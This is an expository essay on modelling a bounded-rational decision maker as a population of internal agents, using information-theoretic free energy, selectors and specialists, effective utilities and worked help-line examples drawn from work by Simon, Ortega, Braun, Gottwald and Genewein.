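# Modelling a Bounded-Rational Decision Maker as a Population of Internal Agents

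## Decisions, information and limited processing

A bounded-rational decision maker, which may be a person, a company or a computer program, has to choose with limited time, memory or computing power, and so cannot weigh every option in every situation. A common way of coping is to decide in steps. On a telephone help line, for example, one employee listens to the start of a call and sends it to a desk, where a colleague answers the question. The company is interested only in the final answer. The help line can be seen as two decision makers, because two people are involved, or as one, because as a whole it takes in a call and gives an answer. If both employees were functions in a single program, with the first returning a desk number that the second takes as its input, "one decision maker" would sound more natural, although information would flow exactly as it did before.

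The number of decision makers matters because it changes which arrangements look good or stable. Two people can settle into a routine that neither could improve by changing only their own part, even though a planner in charge of both parts would see a better one. The following terms distinguish the two readings. The *decision procedure* is everything that happens between hearing the call and giving the answer. Routing and answering are *sub-decisions*, and the desk number is an *upstream output*, a result that a later sub-decision may depend on. The *player* is the whole decision maker, who receives the final payoff. An *internal agent* is a part of the player that a modeller treats as making its own choice, with its own limits, information or goals.

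### Three ways of coping with complexity

The idea of bounded rationality comes from the economist Herbert Simon. The classical theory of choice requires a decision maker to know all the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and compare those consequences on one consistent scale. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described three procedures that people use when they cannot do this.

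One way to decide with limited information and processing is to accept a satisfactory option instead of the best one, which Simon called *satisficing*. The decision maker sets an aspiration level, searches, and stops at the first option that reaches it. The level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Another way is to replace a broad goal with subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. Simon saw this in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two city agencies ran the playgrounds together. They agreed on the purpose of the programme but fought over money, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar of maintenance or play supervision would yield. Each agency judged the budget by its own subgoal. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place for supervised play.

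The remaining procedure is to divide a decision among specialists and coordinate them through lines of communication and authority. The help line does this on a small scale, and Simon thought whole firms and governments work the same way. One risk, as the Milwaukee case shows, is that parts of one organisation may come to measure success differently.

Simon's account is mostly verbal. Comparing a router and a team of specialists with one person who handles every call requires a common measure of how much work each of them does, and information theory supplies a candidate.

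### Measuring a decision in bits

Call the situation that the decision maker faces the *world state* w (here, what the caller wants) and the response the *action* a. World states occur with probabilities ρ(w). A *policy* P(a|w) gives the probability of each action in each world state, and a utility function U(a,w) scores the result. The *expected utility* of a policy is its average score:

⟨U⟩ = Σ_w ρ(w) Σ_a P(a|w) U(a,w)

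A perfectly rational agent picks the policy that makes this number as large as possible. A bounded one starts from a *prior policy* q(a), the probabilities of its actions before it has processed the current input, and ends with a *posterior policy* P(a|w). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it has moved:

D(P‖q) = Σ_a P(a|w) log₂ [P(a|w) / q(a)]

The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows as probability moves to actions that the prior made unlikely. Suppose a help line has four possible answers, one right for each kind of call, and a prior of ¼ on each. If an employee listens and then gives the right answer with certainty, the divergence is log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. A hurried employee might only raise the probability of the right answer to ½ and leave ⅙ on each of the others, which gives a divergence of ½·log₂(2)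 + ½·log₂(⅔), or about 0.21 bits.

In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) use the example of a call centre that receives 24 kinds of call. The calls fall into three topics, each with two subcategories of four kinds. Handling every call perfectly takes log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 bits of information per call. Finding the topic takes about 1.6 bits, finding the subcategory takes 1, and finding the answer within it takes 2. If separate units handle these steps, the total stays the same, but no unit has to process more than 2 bits at a time. Gottwald and Braun deliberately do not distinguish between human and artificial units in this example, because either can process the information.

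### Utility minus the price of information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, turned this measure into a model of a single bounded agent. The agent chooses the posterior policy that maximises

⟨U⟩ − (1/β) ⟨D(P‖q)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for averages over world states. The whole expression has the name *free energy*, after a quantity in physics with the same form. The factor 1/β is the price of information in units of utility. An equivalent way to set up the problem is to fix an *information bound*, the largest average divergence that the agent can afford, and to find the β at which the agent just stays within it.

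The logarithm in the cost follows from three requirements that Ortega and Braun set. The cost of reaching a new state of knowledge must depend only on that state's probability given the old one, less probable states must have higher costs, and the costs of two successive changes must add up to the cost of the combined change. Only a cost proportional to −log(probability) meets all three.

The solution has a closed form:

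P(a|w) = q(a) exp(βU(a,w)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The agent multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows with utility, then rescales. If P* denotes this solution and logarithms are natural, the free energy of any policy P in one world state is (1/β)[log Z(w) − D(P‖P*)]. The divergence is positive unless P equals P*, so every other policy scores lower.

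For the line with four answers, a uniform prior, and a utility of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives these values (β here prices information in natural units, of about 1.44 bits each):

| β | Chance of the right answer | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 bits |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 87% | 1.24 bits |
| 5 | 98% | 1.83 bits |
| very large | 100% | 2 bits |

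When β is near zero, the penalty for using information is so high that the agent acts on its prior. The penalty shrinks as β grows, and at very large β there is almost no penalty and the agent behaves like the perfectly rational one. Each additional amount of information helps less, so the first fifth of a bit doubles the success rate, while the last sixth of a bit adds two percentage points.

An old objection to models of this kind is that an agent unable to solve the original problem seems to need to solve a harder one, which includes the costs of thinking, and then to count the costs of solving that. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent never solves the harder problem. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the formula describes the pattern an outside observer would find in its choices. They illustrate this with an urn of numbered balls, from which someone draws repeatedly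 and keeps the highest number so far. More draws push the result towards the top of the range, much as a larger β does. With numbers from 1 to 10 and a charge of 0.02 per draw, they found that stopping after about 35 draws was best.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a search rule that reproduces the formula exactly. The agent draws a candidate action from its prior, accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest available utility, and draws again if it rejects the candidate. This is close to Simon's satisficing, with U* as the aspiration level and some tolerance for falling short. The rule shows that a simple process can produce the optimal policy, but whether a particular person or program searches this way is an empirical question.

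### The best prior is an average

A player that faces many calls can also choose its prior in advance. Let p(a) be the average of the posteriors over all world states, which is how often the line gives answer a overall. For any prior q, the average cost splits into two parts:

⟨D(P‖q)⟩ = ⟨D(P‖p)⟩ + D(p‖q)

Only the last term depends on q. It is never negative and is zero when q equals p, so the prior that minimizes the expression for a given set of posteriors is their average. With that prior, the expression equals the *mutual information* I(W;A) between world state and action, which is the average number of bits the action reveals about the world state. A line that treats all callers alike has a mutual information of zero.

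Suppose that half of the calls concern billing, a quarter concern repairs, and two other kinds make up an eighth each. A line that always answers correctly must process 2 bits per call if its prior is uniform, but only 1.75 bits if its prior is ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛. A better prior helps more when the agent can process less information. An agent that can process nothing and has a uniform prior is right a quarter of the time. With the best prior, it gives everyone the billing answer and is right half of the time.

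Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, interpret abstraction as a result of limited information processing. In their example, a shop recommends a second item to each customer. Cheese is the best recommendation for someone who bought grapes and yields 3 units of utility. The fruit category's best-seller yields 2.2 units, whether the customer bought grapes, strawberries or limes. As the limit on processing tightens, the shop does better to recommend the best-seller to all fruit buyers without distinguishing between fruits.

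The prior and posterior depend on each other here, so the solution uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which updates each in turn until neither changes. This requires knowing how often each world state occurs. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, showed that an agent without this knowledge does best to estimate the frequencies from past cases by Bayes' rule. So far, the agent has one prior for all its inputs. The model starts to contain several agents when the prior varies with an upstream output.

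### What the cost leaves out

The divergence measures information but is a poor guide to computing time. Gottwald and Braun compare two ways of finding an entry in a list. Checking entries one by one can take 24 steps for a list of 24. If the list is in order, a search that halves it at each step needs about five. Both methods reduce 24 options to one, so both process 4.6 bits.

The divergence is only loosely linked to effort. Genewein and colleagues showed that, under the accept-or-reject search, the average number of draws is at least two to the power of the divergence in bits. For the hurried employee, whose divergence is 0.21 bits, the minimum is 1.15 draws, but the search rule takes 2. Ortega and Braun left the question of how the divergence relates to the running time and memory of algorithms for later work.

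*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reports the economist Christopher Sims's view that psychologists might find such a general cost measure unsatisfying, since it gives no insight into where the limits come from, while economists might be content with it. Additivity matters more to the question of one agent or several. Gottwald and Braun proved that the divergence is an additive cost, so a decision has the same total cost whether it is made in one step or two. Under many other cost measures, splitting a decision can lower the total. A model built on the divergence therefore leaves out savings that a real division of labour may bring, and any advantage for specialists in such a model has to come from the limits on each unit.

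### Trees, information sets and recall

Bits measure how much information a sub-decision processes. Game theory adds an exact description of the information available to each sub-decision. A *decision tree* shows the possible courses of a decision procedure as branching paths, with chance events and choices at the forks and payoffs at the ends. In a small help line, for example, chance first produces a billing call or a fault report, with equal probability. The first sub-decision receives the call and presses key 1 or key 2. The second gives the billing answer or the repair answer, and a correct answer has a payoff of 1. The second sub-decision can arise at four points in the tree: billing-1, billing-2, fault-1 and fault-2.

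An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when it acts. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define a player as having *perfect recall* if, within each of its information sets, all points share the same history of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise the player has *imperfect recall*, meaning that at some point it has forgotten information it had or choices it made earlier.

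| What reaches the second sub-decision | Points it cannot tell apart | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the key | None | Perfect |
| The key only | Billing-1 and fault-1; billing-2 and fault-2 | Imperfect: the player once knew the call |
| The call only | Billing-1 and billing-2; fault-1 and fault-2 | Imperfect: the player once knew the key |

A player can lack information without having forgotten it. If the first sub-decision had also pressed its key without hearing the call, the second would face the same groups as in the middle row, but the player would have perfect recall because it never had the missing information. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) makes the same distinction and uses the term *imperfect information* only for moves by chance or by others that the player could not observe.

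The middle row is the help line from the beginning, with a desk that receives only a number. The colleague at the desk never heard the start of the call, whereas the player in the single program had that information and lost it. The tree is the same in both cases. Berker and colleagues note that one can treat a team as a single player with imperfect recall, and the *agent form* of a game does the reverse, giving each information set its own agent. In software the loss is often deliberate, as in poker programs that drop less important details of past play to keep the game small enough to solve. The loss need not lead to worse decisions. If the first sub-decision presses 1 for billing and 2 for faults, and the second answers accordingly, every caller gets the right answer. But the right response to key 1 then depends entirely on how the first sub-decision uses it.

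## When a sequence of sub-decisions counts as several agents

A key press can reach the second half of the help line in two ways. In one office, a single colleague takes every call and uses the number shown on a screen to decide what to answer. This colleague begins each call expecting either kind of question and has to revise that expectation when the number appears. In another office, key 1 rings the billing desk and key 2 rings the repair desk. The specialists at these desks don't have to revise their expectations, because each specialist expects one kind of question from the start.

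Gottwald and Braun turned this difference into a rule for counting agents. In their 2018 model, an agent is the smallest decision-making unit, and it changes one prior policy into a posterior policy in one step. A later step is one agent if its prior q(a) is the same whatever happened upstream. If its prior q(a|x) depends on an upstream output x, the step has a different agent for each value of x. So the second step is one agent in the office with the screen and two agents in the office with the desks. The agent form of a game, which has one agent per information set, would have two agents at that step in both offices.

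Gottwald and Braun assume, as a matter of definition, that no agent has several priors; they do not derive this as a result. The question is how much depends on that definition.

### Inputs and selectors

A later step can use an earlier step's output as an input or as a selector. An *input* is something the later step has to process, so it affects that step's posterior but not its prior. A *selector* determines which prior the step starts from. For example, if the third step starts from q(x₃|x₁) and ends with P(x₃|x₁,x₂), then x₁ is a selector and x₂ is an input. One output can also have both roles, as in one of Gottwald and Braun's three-step arrangements, where the first step's output is an input to the second step and selects the agent for the third.

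The roles matter because only inputs add to the cost of the later step. With the best priors, a step uses this much information on average:

I(inputs; output | selectors)

This is a *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that someone who already knows the selectors learns about the inputs from the output. When billing and fault calls are equally common, the colleague with the screen moves from a prior of ½ on each answer to certainty, which takes 1 bit. The specialists at the separate desks use 0 bits, since each already has a prior of 1 on the right answer. In both offices, the first employee uses 1 bit to press the right key. The total is therefore 2 bits with the screen and 1 bit with the desks, although callers get the same answers.

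### Three ways to connect two steps

With two steps, there are three possible connections. In the *serial* case, the second step has a single prior and sees only x, as in the office with the screen. The two steps together use I(W;X) + I(X;A) bits. Each step is one agent, so the procedure has two. Genewein and colleagues use this case as a model of perception and action, in which an animal forms an impression of another animal's size and then decides from that impression alone whether to hunt or flee. Whatever the first step leaves out is lost to the second, so the action can carry no more information about the world than the weaker of the two steps lets through:

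I(W;A) ≤ min{I(W;X), I(X;A)}

A serial help line that must distinguish four equally common kinds of call needs 2 bits at each step, so dividing the work this way does not reduce the amount of information either employee has to process.

In the *parallel* case, x selects the prior and the second step also has access to the world state. Genewein and colleagues compare this to a general practitioner who chooses a specialist, who then examines the patient. Each specialist follows the same formula as a single bounded agent, but starts from their own prior q(a|x). The two steps use I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) bits, and the information from each can add up. If the practitioner distinguishes heart patients from lung patients, this narrows down the treatments, so the specialist needs only enough information to choose among the rest. The first step counts as one agent, and the second as one agent for each value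 of x.

The third possibility is a second step that has a single prior and sees both x and the world state. Gottwald and Braun point out that this is equivalent to a single step. Any such procedure gives each answer with some frequency in each world state. One agent that hears the call directly can match these frequencies using I(W;A) bits. That is never more than the I(W,X;A) bits that the second step uses, and the agent also avoids the processing needed to produce x. The best procedure of this kind therefore ignores x.

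A note from a colleague often saves work even for someone who can hear the whole call, so the result sounds odd at first. In this model, a note saves work only by changing where the reader starts, and a note that does this is a selector.

Genewein and colleagues also put the serial and parallel cases into one model with three penalties. The first applies to choosing x, the second to moving from the overall prior p(a) to the prior p(a|x), and the third to moving from p(a|x) to the final policy. In the parallel case the second penalty is zero. In the serial case the third is so high that the action depends on the world state only through x. Between these extremes, changing priors carries a small penalty, such as the time a program takes to load a set of parameters or read them from memory, or the time an employee takes to open the billing handbook before answering. The criterion distinguishes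 sharply between an input and a selector, but in this model the difference is a matter of degree that depends on the penalties.

### Counting the agents

A step has one agent for each combination of values its selectors can take, so a step without selectors has one agent. Gottwald and Braun apply this rule to a procedure with three steps, all of which receive the world state as input. The first step has three possible outputs, and its output selects the agent for the second step. The second step has two possible outputs, and the first two outputs together select the agent for the third. The three steps therefore have 1, 3 and 3 × 2 = 6 agents, or ten in all. In their call centre example, the first agent could recognise the topic, one of the next three the subcategory, and one of the last six would choose the answer. Each call involves only three of the ten agents.

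The same number of agents at each level can be organised differently. Suppose the second step has six possible outputs and alone selects the agent for the third. The levels still have 1, 3 and 6 agents, but each middle agent can pass a call to any of the six below it, not just two. If the first agent makes a mistake, the middle level can still correct it. Ten agents can also form a system with two selectors that receive the call independently, one choosing among two values and the other among four, and eight agents at the last step.

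The rule counts every agent that a model makes available, whether or not it does anything distinctive. If the selector never uses one of its values, the corresponding agent never acts but still counts. If the priors q(a|x) are identical for all x, I(X;A) is zero and agents with the same limits are interchangeable, but the count stays the same. In the notebook that Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015) published with their article, the user sets the number of specialists before the calculation, which then determines what each one does.

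### One joint choice

A harder test for the criterion is a single employee who presses the key and then gives the answer. This employee chooses a pair (x,a). Gottwald and Braun model a single agent with such a choice by a joint prior q(x,a), but every joint prior factors into two parts:

q(x,a) = q(x) q(a|x)

Suppose the employee's prior is 0.4 for key 1 with the billing answer, 0.4 for key 2 with the repair answer, and 0.1 for each mismatched pair. Then the prior for each key is 0.5, and the prior for the billing answer is 0.8 after key 1 and 0.2 after key 2. The single agent's joint prior therefore already implies a conditional prior for the answer after each key. By the criterion, the same probabilities describe one agent if the modeller writes them as a joint prior, but three agents if the modeller writes them as a selector with two specialists.

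The costs agree as well, because the divergence is additive, as Gottwald and Braun proved. For a pair, the *chain rule* expresses this additivity:

D(P(x,a|w)‖q(x,a)) = D(P(x|w)‖q(x)) + Σ_x P(x|w) D(P(a|x,w)‖q(a|x))

Averaged over world states, and with the best priors, this becomes

I(W;X) + I(W;A|X) = I(W;X,A) = I(W;A) + I(W;X|A) ≥ I(W;A)

The left-hand side is the information that the parallel system uses. The middle expression is the information that one agent uses to choose the pair. An agent that chooses only the answer needs I(W;A). The difference between these last two quantities, I(W;X|A), is the information about the call that the key reveals and the answer does not. It is zero if, for example, no two desks give the same answer, because the answer then shows which key the employee pressed.

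When every step trades information against utility at the same rate, splitting a decision gains nothing. The parallel system processes as much information as one joint choice, and a single agent that gives the same answers directly never processes more. Genewein and colleagues list the joint choice as a special case of their model, which arises when selection and the specialists' work have the same rate and changing priors carries no penalty.

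This argument depends on the cost measure. Suppose the cost is the sum of the squared relative changes in each option's probability, weighted by the prior. Moving from four equally likely answers to one certain answer then costs ¼·3² + ¾·1² = 3 units. Moving from four to two and then from two to one costs 1 unit each time, or 2 in total. The lower total cost is a reason to decide in two steps, but it doesn't imply two agents, because one person can take both steps.

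The economists Bloedel and Zhong make a general version of this point in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*. They start with a *direct cost* of information and let the decision maker gather information in the least costly sequence of steps. The total is the *indirect cost*. This total already reflects the best way of splitting the work, so further splitting cannot reduce it. They call this property *sequential learning-proofness*. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018) takes the same approach and makes optimal step-by-step gathering its basic axiom.

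Mutual information has this property, and according to *Modeling information acquisition* (2025), so do all *uniformly posterior-separable* costs. These costs measure the average fall in uncertainty about the world state, and they allow measures of uncertainty other than Shannon's. If uncertainty falls from 2 units to 1.2 and then to 0.5, the two steps cost 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to the 1.5 units that a single fall would cost. This is compatible with the squared cost above, which depends on changes in the probabilities of actions rather than changes in beliefs about the world. If a decision maker already makes its sub-decisions in the lowest-cost order, the case for modelling it as several agents must rest on something other than total cost.

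### Separate limits

It can come from limits that apply to each agent separately. Suppose that a help line receives four equally common kinds of call: billing questions and faults, each from households and businesses. Each kind has its own right answer, so perfect service takes 2 bits per call. One version of the line is a single agent. The other has a selector that recognises the topic and two specialists who tell households from businesses. With the best policies, they give the right answer this often:

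| Limit on information | One agent | Selector and two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per call in total | 81% | 81% |
| 2 bits per call in total | 100% | 100% |
| 1 bit per call for each agent | 81% | 100% |

In the first row, the selector uses 0.45 bits and finds the right desk for 87% of calls. The specialists use the other 0.55 bits and correctly answer 93% of the calls that reach the right desk, and 0.87 × 0.93 is about 0.81. The single agent reaches the same figure with the same total of 1 bit. The division matters only in the last row, where each call passes through two agents with 1 bit each, so the line has 2 bits for each call. The advantage comes from extra capacity that no single agent could have, not from more efficient use of the same capacity. A serial line with 1 bit at each step could not match it, because at most 1 bit would get through.

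Genewein and colleagues give a similar example with six types of disease, which take about 2.6 bits to tell apart. They assume that the cheap processing units available can each handle at most 1.58 bits. A single unit would have to treat some diseases less well. A selector with three specialists stays within the limit at every step and still gives every patient the best treatment.

The limits must also be separate, so that one agent cannot use another's spare capacity. Suppose that both kinds of fault call have the same right answer, while household and business billing calls still need different ones. After the selector has identified the topic, billing calls take 1 more bit and fault calls take none. If one colleague handles all calls at the second step and has an average limit of 0.5 bits, the colleague can use no bits on fault calls and 1 bit on each billing call, and so answer everything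 correctly. If two specialists have 0.5 bits each, the billing specialist cannot use the repair specialist's spare half-bit and answers only 89% of billing calls correctly.

The criterion counts priors, and the second step has two in both versions, so it gives two agents even when one colleague does all the work. Gottwald and Braun's equations record the difference in the price of information, β. Their model of several steps has one β_k for each step, whereas their model of several agents has a β_k(x) for each value of the selector. If β is the same throughout the procedure, the parallel system is a joint choice described differently. If β differs between steps, or between agents within a step, the differences are a fact about the decision maker that the joint description leaves out.

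Different penalties per unit of information processed do not guarantee a division of labour between the selector and the specialists. If the specialists' penalty is no higher than the selector's, the chain rule implies that one agent with the specialists' penalty can do at least as well alone. If the selector's penalty is lower and there are enough specialists, the selector can do all the information processing by sending each kind of input to a specialist that always gives the same response. When Genewein and colleagues raised the number of specialists in the medical example from three to six, the specialists no longer had to process any information. In their model, both levels process information only if the selector's penalty is lower and there are too few specialists for selection alone to determine every response. They leave open whether hierarchies need this condition in general or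 whether other advantages, such as easier adaptation to a changing environment, could also justify them.

### What behaviour reveals

Someone who observes only calls and answers sees none of these prices and limits. Hihn, Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*, describe the visible behaviour of a selector with several experts as a mixture of the experts' policies:

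P(a|w) = Σ_x P(x|w) P(a|x,w)

The observer knows the left-hand side, but many combinations on the right produce it. In the first row of the table, the single agent and the three-agent line even make the same mistakes, giving each of the three wrong answers to about 6% of callers. Perfect service could come from one agent with 2 bits, two agents in series with 2 bits each, or a selector and two specialists, who may specialise by topic or by type of customer. It could also come from five agents, if a selector with 2 bits chooses among four specialists who each know a single answer.

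A change in the limits can provide further evidence. If the billing specialist can no longer process anything and the office does not reorganise, half of all billing callers get the wrong answer, while callers reporting faults are unaffected. A single agent with a lower overall limit does best to spread its errors evenly over the four kinds of call. But uneven errors do not prove that there are several agents, since Gottwald and Braun's 2019 model also allows a single decision maker to have a separate limit for each world state. To tell which is the case, an observer would have to find out how the line works inside, including whether one desk can use another's spare capacity.

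## How each internal agent's goal is derived from the whole

The manager of a help line, unlike an outside observer, knows how the line works inside and what limits each employee has. It is harder for the manager to tell each employee what to aim for, because the company values only the final answer. The specialists who give that answer have a clear goal, but the employee who presses the key never answers a caller, so the manager has to work out what a good key press is worth. The 2018 model by Gottwald and Braun derives this value, and the goal of every other internal agent, from one objective for the player.

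### The player's objective

Suppose that step k of a decision procedure changes a prior q_k into a posterior P_k, and that 1/β_k is its price of information. The *multi-step free energy* is the expected utility of the final action minus the priced cost of every step:

⟨U⟩ − Σ_k (1/β_k) ⟨D(P_k‖q_k)⟩

Each prior appears in only one of the costs, so the best prior is again the average of the posteriors, taken separately for each value of the selectors. The cost of a step is then its price times its conditional mutual information. Mutual information appears here because the costs use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026), the same trade-off with any other divergence produces a measure of information other than Shannon's.

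Agents within one step can have different limits, so the *multi-agent free energy* gives each agent its own price. Let s be one combination of selector values at step k, and therefore one agent. Let In_k be the inputs of the step and X_k its output:

⟨U⟩ − Σ_k Σ_s [p(s)/β_k(s)] I(In_k; X_k | s)

The weight p(s) is how often the selectors choose that agent. A specialist who takes a tenth of the calls and uses 2 bits on each adds 0.2 bits to the line's average, penalized at that specialist's rate per bit. The weight does not relax the specialist's own information bound, which applies to the average over the calls the specialist receives. A specialist with a bound of 1 bit cannot average 2 bits per call, however rare the calls are.

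### The effective utility of an upstream agent

To find the goal of one agent, hold the policies of all the others fixed and see which parts of the objective this agent can still change. It cannot change the costs of earlier steps, because information flows only forward. It can change the final utility, its own cost and the costs of later steps. The final utility minus the later costs is the agent's *effective utility*:

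F_k = E[U(a,w) − Σ_{i>k} (1/β_i) log(P_i/q_i)]

The average E covers everything that remains uncertain once step k has produced its output. For a desk that receives only a key number, this includes the calls that could have led to that key. What remains is the problem of a single bounded agent with F_k in place of U, so the solution has the familiar form:

P_k = q_k exp(β_k F_k) / Z_k

The employee at the first desk should therefore send each call to the colleague who offers the best trade-off between answer quality and processing effort. Identifying the call's topic correctly has no value in itself.

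This derivation treats the later priors as fixed, although they are averages that shift when an upstream policy changes. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) explains why this is harmless for small changes for a single decision maker. A prior that equals the average posterior already minimises the cost, so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on the cost. The same reasoning applies to the prior of each later step.

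Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, interpret the free energy of later decisions as a *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that the decision maker would accept in place of those decisions. For example, a specialist might choose between two answers, with a prior of ½ on each, a utility of 1 for the right one and β = 1. This specialist is right 73% of the time and incurs a processing penalty of 0.11, so it is worth a guaranteed 0.62 to the selector. That value would rise to 1, the utility of the best answer, if processing carried no penalty, and fall to 0.5, the average utility under the prior, if the penalty were too high to allow any processing.

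An experiment by Genewein and colleagues shows how strongly penalties at a later step can shape an earlier one. In their example, an animal judges another animal's size and then hunts or flees. The other animals are small, medium or large, with three sizes in each group, and only the large ones are dangerous. When the penalty for using information was low at both steps, the best perceptual step used about 2 bits to distinguish the three small sizes and to separate medium animals from large ones. It did not distinguish sizes within the medium or large group, because no response depended on them.

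Genewein and colleagues then increased the penalty on information tenfold at the action step and left it unchanged at the perceptual step. The best perceptual step stopped separating small from medium prey, because the higher penalty now outweighed the benefit of acting differently towards them. For comparison, they tested a sensor that reported the true size with random noise. It achieved about the same utility, roughly 3 units, but used more information.

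### Three levels

In the ten-agent arrangement described earlier, the first agent chooses among three middle agents, and the chosen agent chooses between two final agents. All of them hear the call. The whole player's free energy is the average of

U(a,w) − (1/β₁) log[P₁(x₁|w)/q₁(x₁)] − (1/β₂(x₁)) log[P₂(x₂|x₁,w)/q₂(x₂|x₁)] − (1/β₃(x₁,x₂)) log[P₃(a|x₁,x₂,w)/q₃(a|x₁,x₂)]

over world states, intermediate outputs and actions. The first term is the value of the answer, and the others are the costs of the three levels. The final agents have no one after them, so their effective utility is U itself. For a middle agent, the effective utility of choosing final agent x₂ is

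F₂(w,x₁,x₂) = Σ_a P₃(a|x₁,x₂,w) { U(a,w) − (1/β₃(x₁,x₂)) log[P₃(a|x₁,x₂,w)/q₃(a|x₁,x₂)] }

This is how well the final agent handles the call on average, minus what it costs that agent to do so. For the first agent, the effective utility of choosing middle agent x₁ is

F₁(w,x₁) = Σ_{x₂} P₂(x₂|x₁,w) { F₂(w,x₁,x₂) − (1/β₂(x₁)) log[P₂(x₂|x₁,w)/q₂(x₂|x₁)] }

F₂ already contains the final answer and the cost of the last level, so F₁ has only to average it over the middle agent's choices and subtract the middle agent's own cost. The three policies are then

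P₁(x₁|w) = q₁(x₁) exp(β₁F₁) / Z₁(w)

P₂(x₂|x₁,w) = q₂(x₂|x₁) exp(β₂(x₁)F₂) / Z₂(w,x₁)

P₃(a|x₁,x₂,w) = q₃(a|x₁,x₂) exp(β₃(x₁,x₂)U) / Z₃(w,x₁,x₂)

The call centre with 24 kinds of call shows how different the local goals can be. Gottwald and Braun give the best answer to a call a utility of 1, other answers from the same subcategory 0.85, other answers from the same topic 0.7, and all remaining answers 0. Suppose the final agents can process no information, so each gives the four answers of its subcategory equally often. A final agent in the right subcategory is then worth (1 + 3 × 0.85)/4 ≈ 0.89 to the middle agent, and one in another subcategory of the same topic is worth 0.7, so the middle agent gains only about 0.19 by choosing the right subcategory.

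If the middle agent has β₂ = 10 and a prior of ½ on each subcategory, it finds the right one for 87% of calls. Its average utility is 0.86, or 0.83 after subtracting a penalty of 0.03 for processing information. A middle agent for the right topic is therefore worth 0.83 to the first agent, and one for the wrong topic is worth nothing. The difference in value between a right and a wrong choice is more than four times as large for the first agent as for the middle agent, although the company has only one utility function.

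### Solving for all agents in turn

The agents' policies depend on one another. The selector has to know how the specialists work before it can judge their value, and the specialists' best priors depend on which calls the selector sends them. Gottwald and Braun solve this with an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It begins with some joint distribution of world states, intermediate outputs and actions, and goes through the steps of the procedure from first to last. At each step it does the following:

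1. Compute the effective utility of every possible output, using the current policies of the later steps.
2. Update the posterior by multiplying the prior by exp(β_k F_k) and rescaling.
3. Update the prior by averaging the new posterior over the inputs that reach each agent.
4. Update the joint distribution by multiplying the frequencies of the world states by the posteriors of all the steps.

After the last step, the algorithm returns to the first. It stops when a full round changes the joint distribution by less than a chosen tolerance.

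The algorithm takes prices as input, but a manager is more likely to know the employees' information bounds. Gottwald and Braun therefore ran the algorithm with 10,000 combinations of prices for each arrangement of agents and each task, and looked for the best result that respected the bounds.

### Two specialists by hand

As an example of the calculation, half of the calls to a small help line concern billing and half concern faults. A selector sends each call to one of two specialists, who hears it and gives either the billing answer or the repair answer. The right answer has a utility of 1. The selector has β₁ = 5 and both specialists have β₂ = 1, so each natural unit of information subtracts 0.2 from utility when the selector processes it and 1 when a specialist does.

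At the start, the selector sends calls to either specialist at random. The specialists ignore what callers say. Specialist 1 gives the billing answer 60% of the time, and specialist 2 gives it 40% of the time. These frequencies are also their priors.

In the first round, the selector's effective utility for a billing call is 0.6 with specialist 1 and 0.4 with specialist 2, since neither has any processing costs yet. The new probability of sending a billing call to specialist 1 is

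½e^(5×0.6) / (½e^(5×0.6) + ½e^(5×0.4)) ≈ 0.73

Fault calls go to specialist 2 with the same probability, so the selector's prior remains ½ for each specialist. Next, the specialists update their policies. For a billing call, specialist 1 now gives the billing answer with probability 0.6e/(0.6e + 0.4) ≈ 0.80. For a fault call, this probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4e) ≈ 0.36. Since 73% of this specialist's calls now concern billing, the new prior on the billing answer is 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.36 ≈ 0.68. Specialist 2 moves equally far in the other direction.

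In the second round, the specialists have processing costs. Specialist 1 answers billing calls correctly with probability 0.803 at a cost of 0.036, so it is worth 0.767 for a billing call. It answers fault calls correctly with probability 0.64 at a cost of 0.22, so it is worth 0.42 for a fault call. By symmetry, specialist 2 is worth 0.42 for a billing call. The gap between the specialists has grown from 0.2 to about 0.35, and the selector now sends 85% of billing calls to specialist 1. Specialist 1's probability of giving the billing answer rises to 0.85 for billing calls and 0.44 for fault calls, and its prior rises to 0.79.

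| Stage | Billing calls sent to specialist 1 | Specialist 1's prior on the billing answer | Correct answers | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 73% | 0.68 | 76% | 0.65 |
| After round 2 | 85% | 0.79 | 81% | 0.70 |
| After many rounds | 99.3% | 1.00 | 99.3% | 0.86 |

The specialists separate because each update strengthens the next. A small difference in their habits leads the selector to divide the calls between them, which makes their habits differ more. In the end they process no information, like the six specialists in the medical example. If the 60% and 40% had been reversed, specialist 1 would have become the repair specialist, with the same result for the company.

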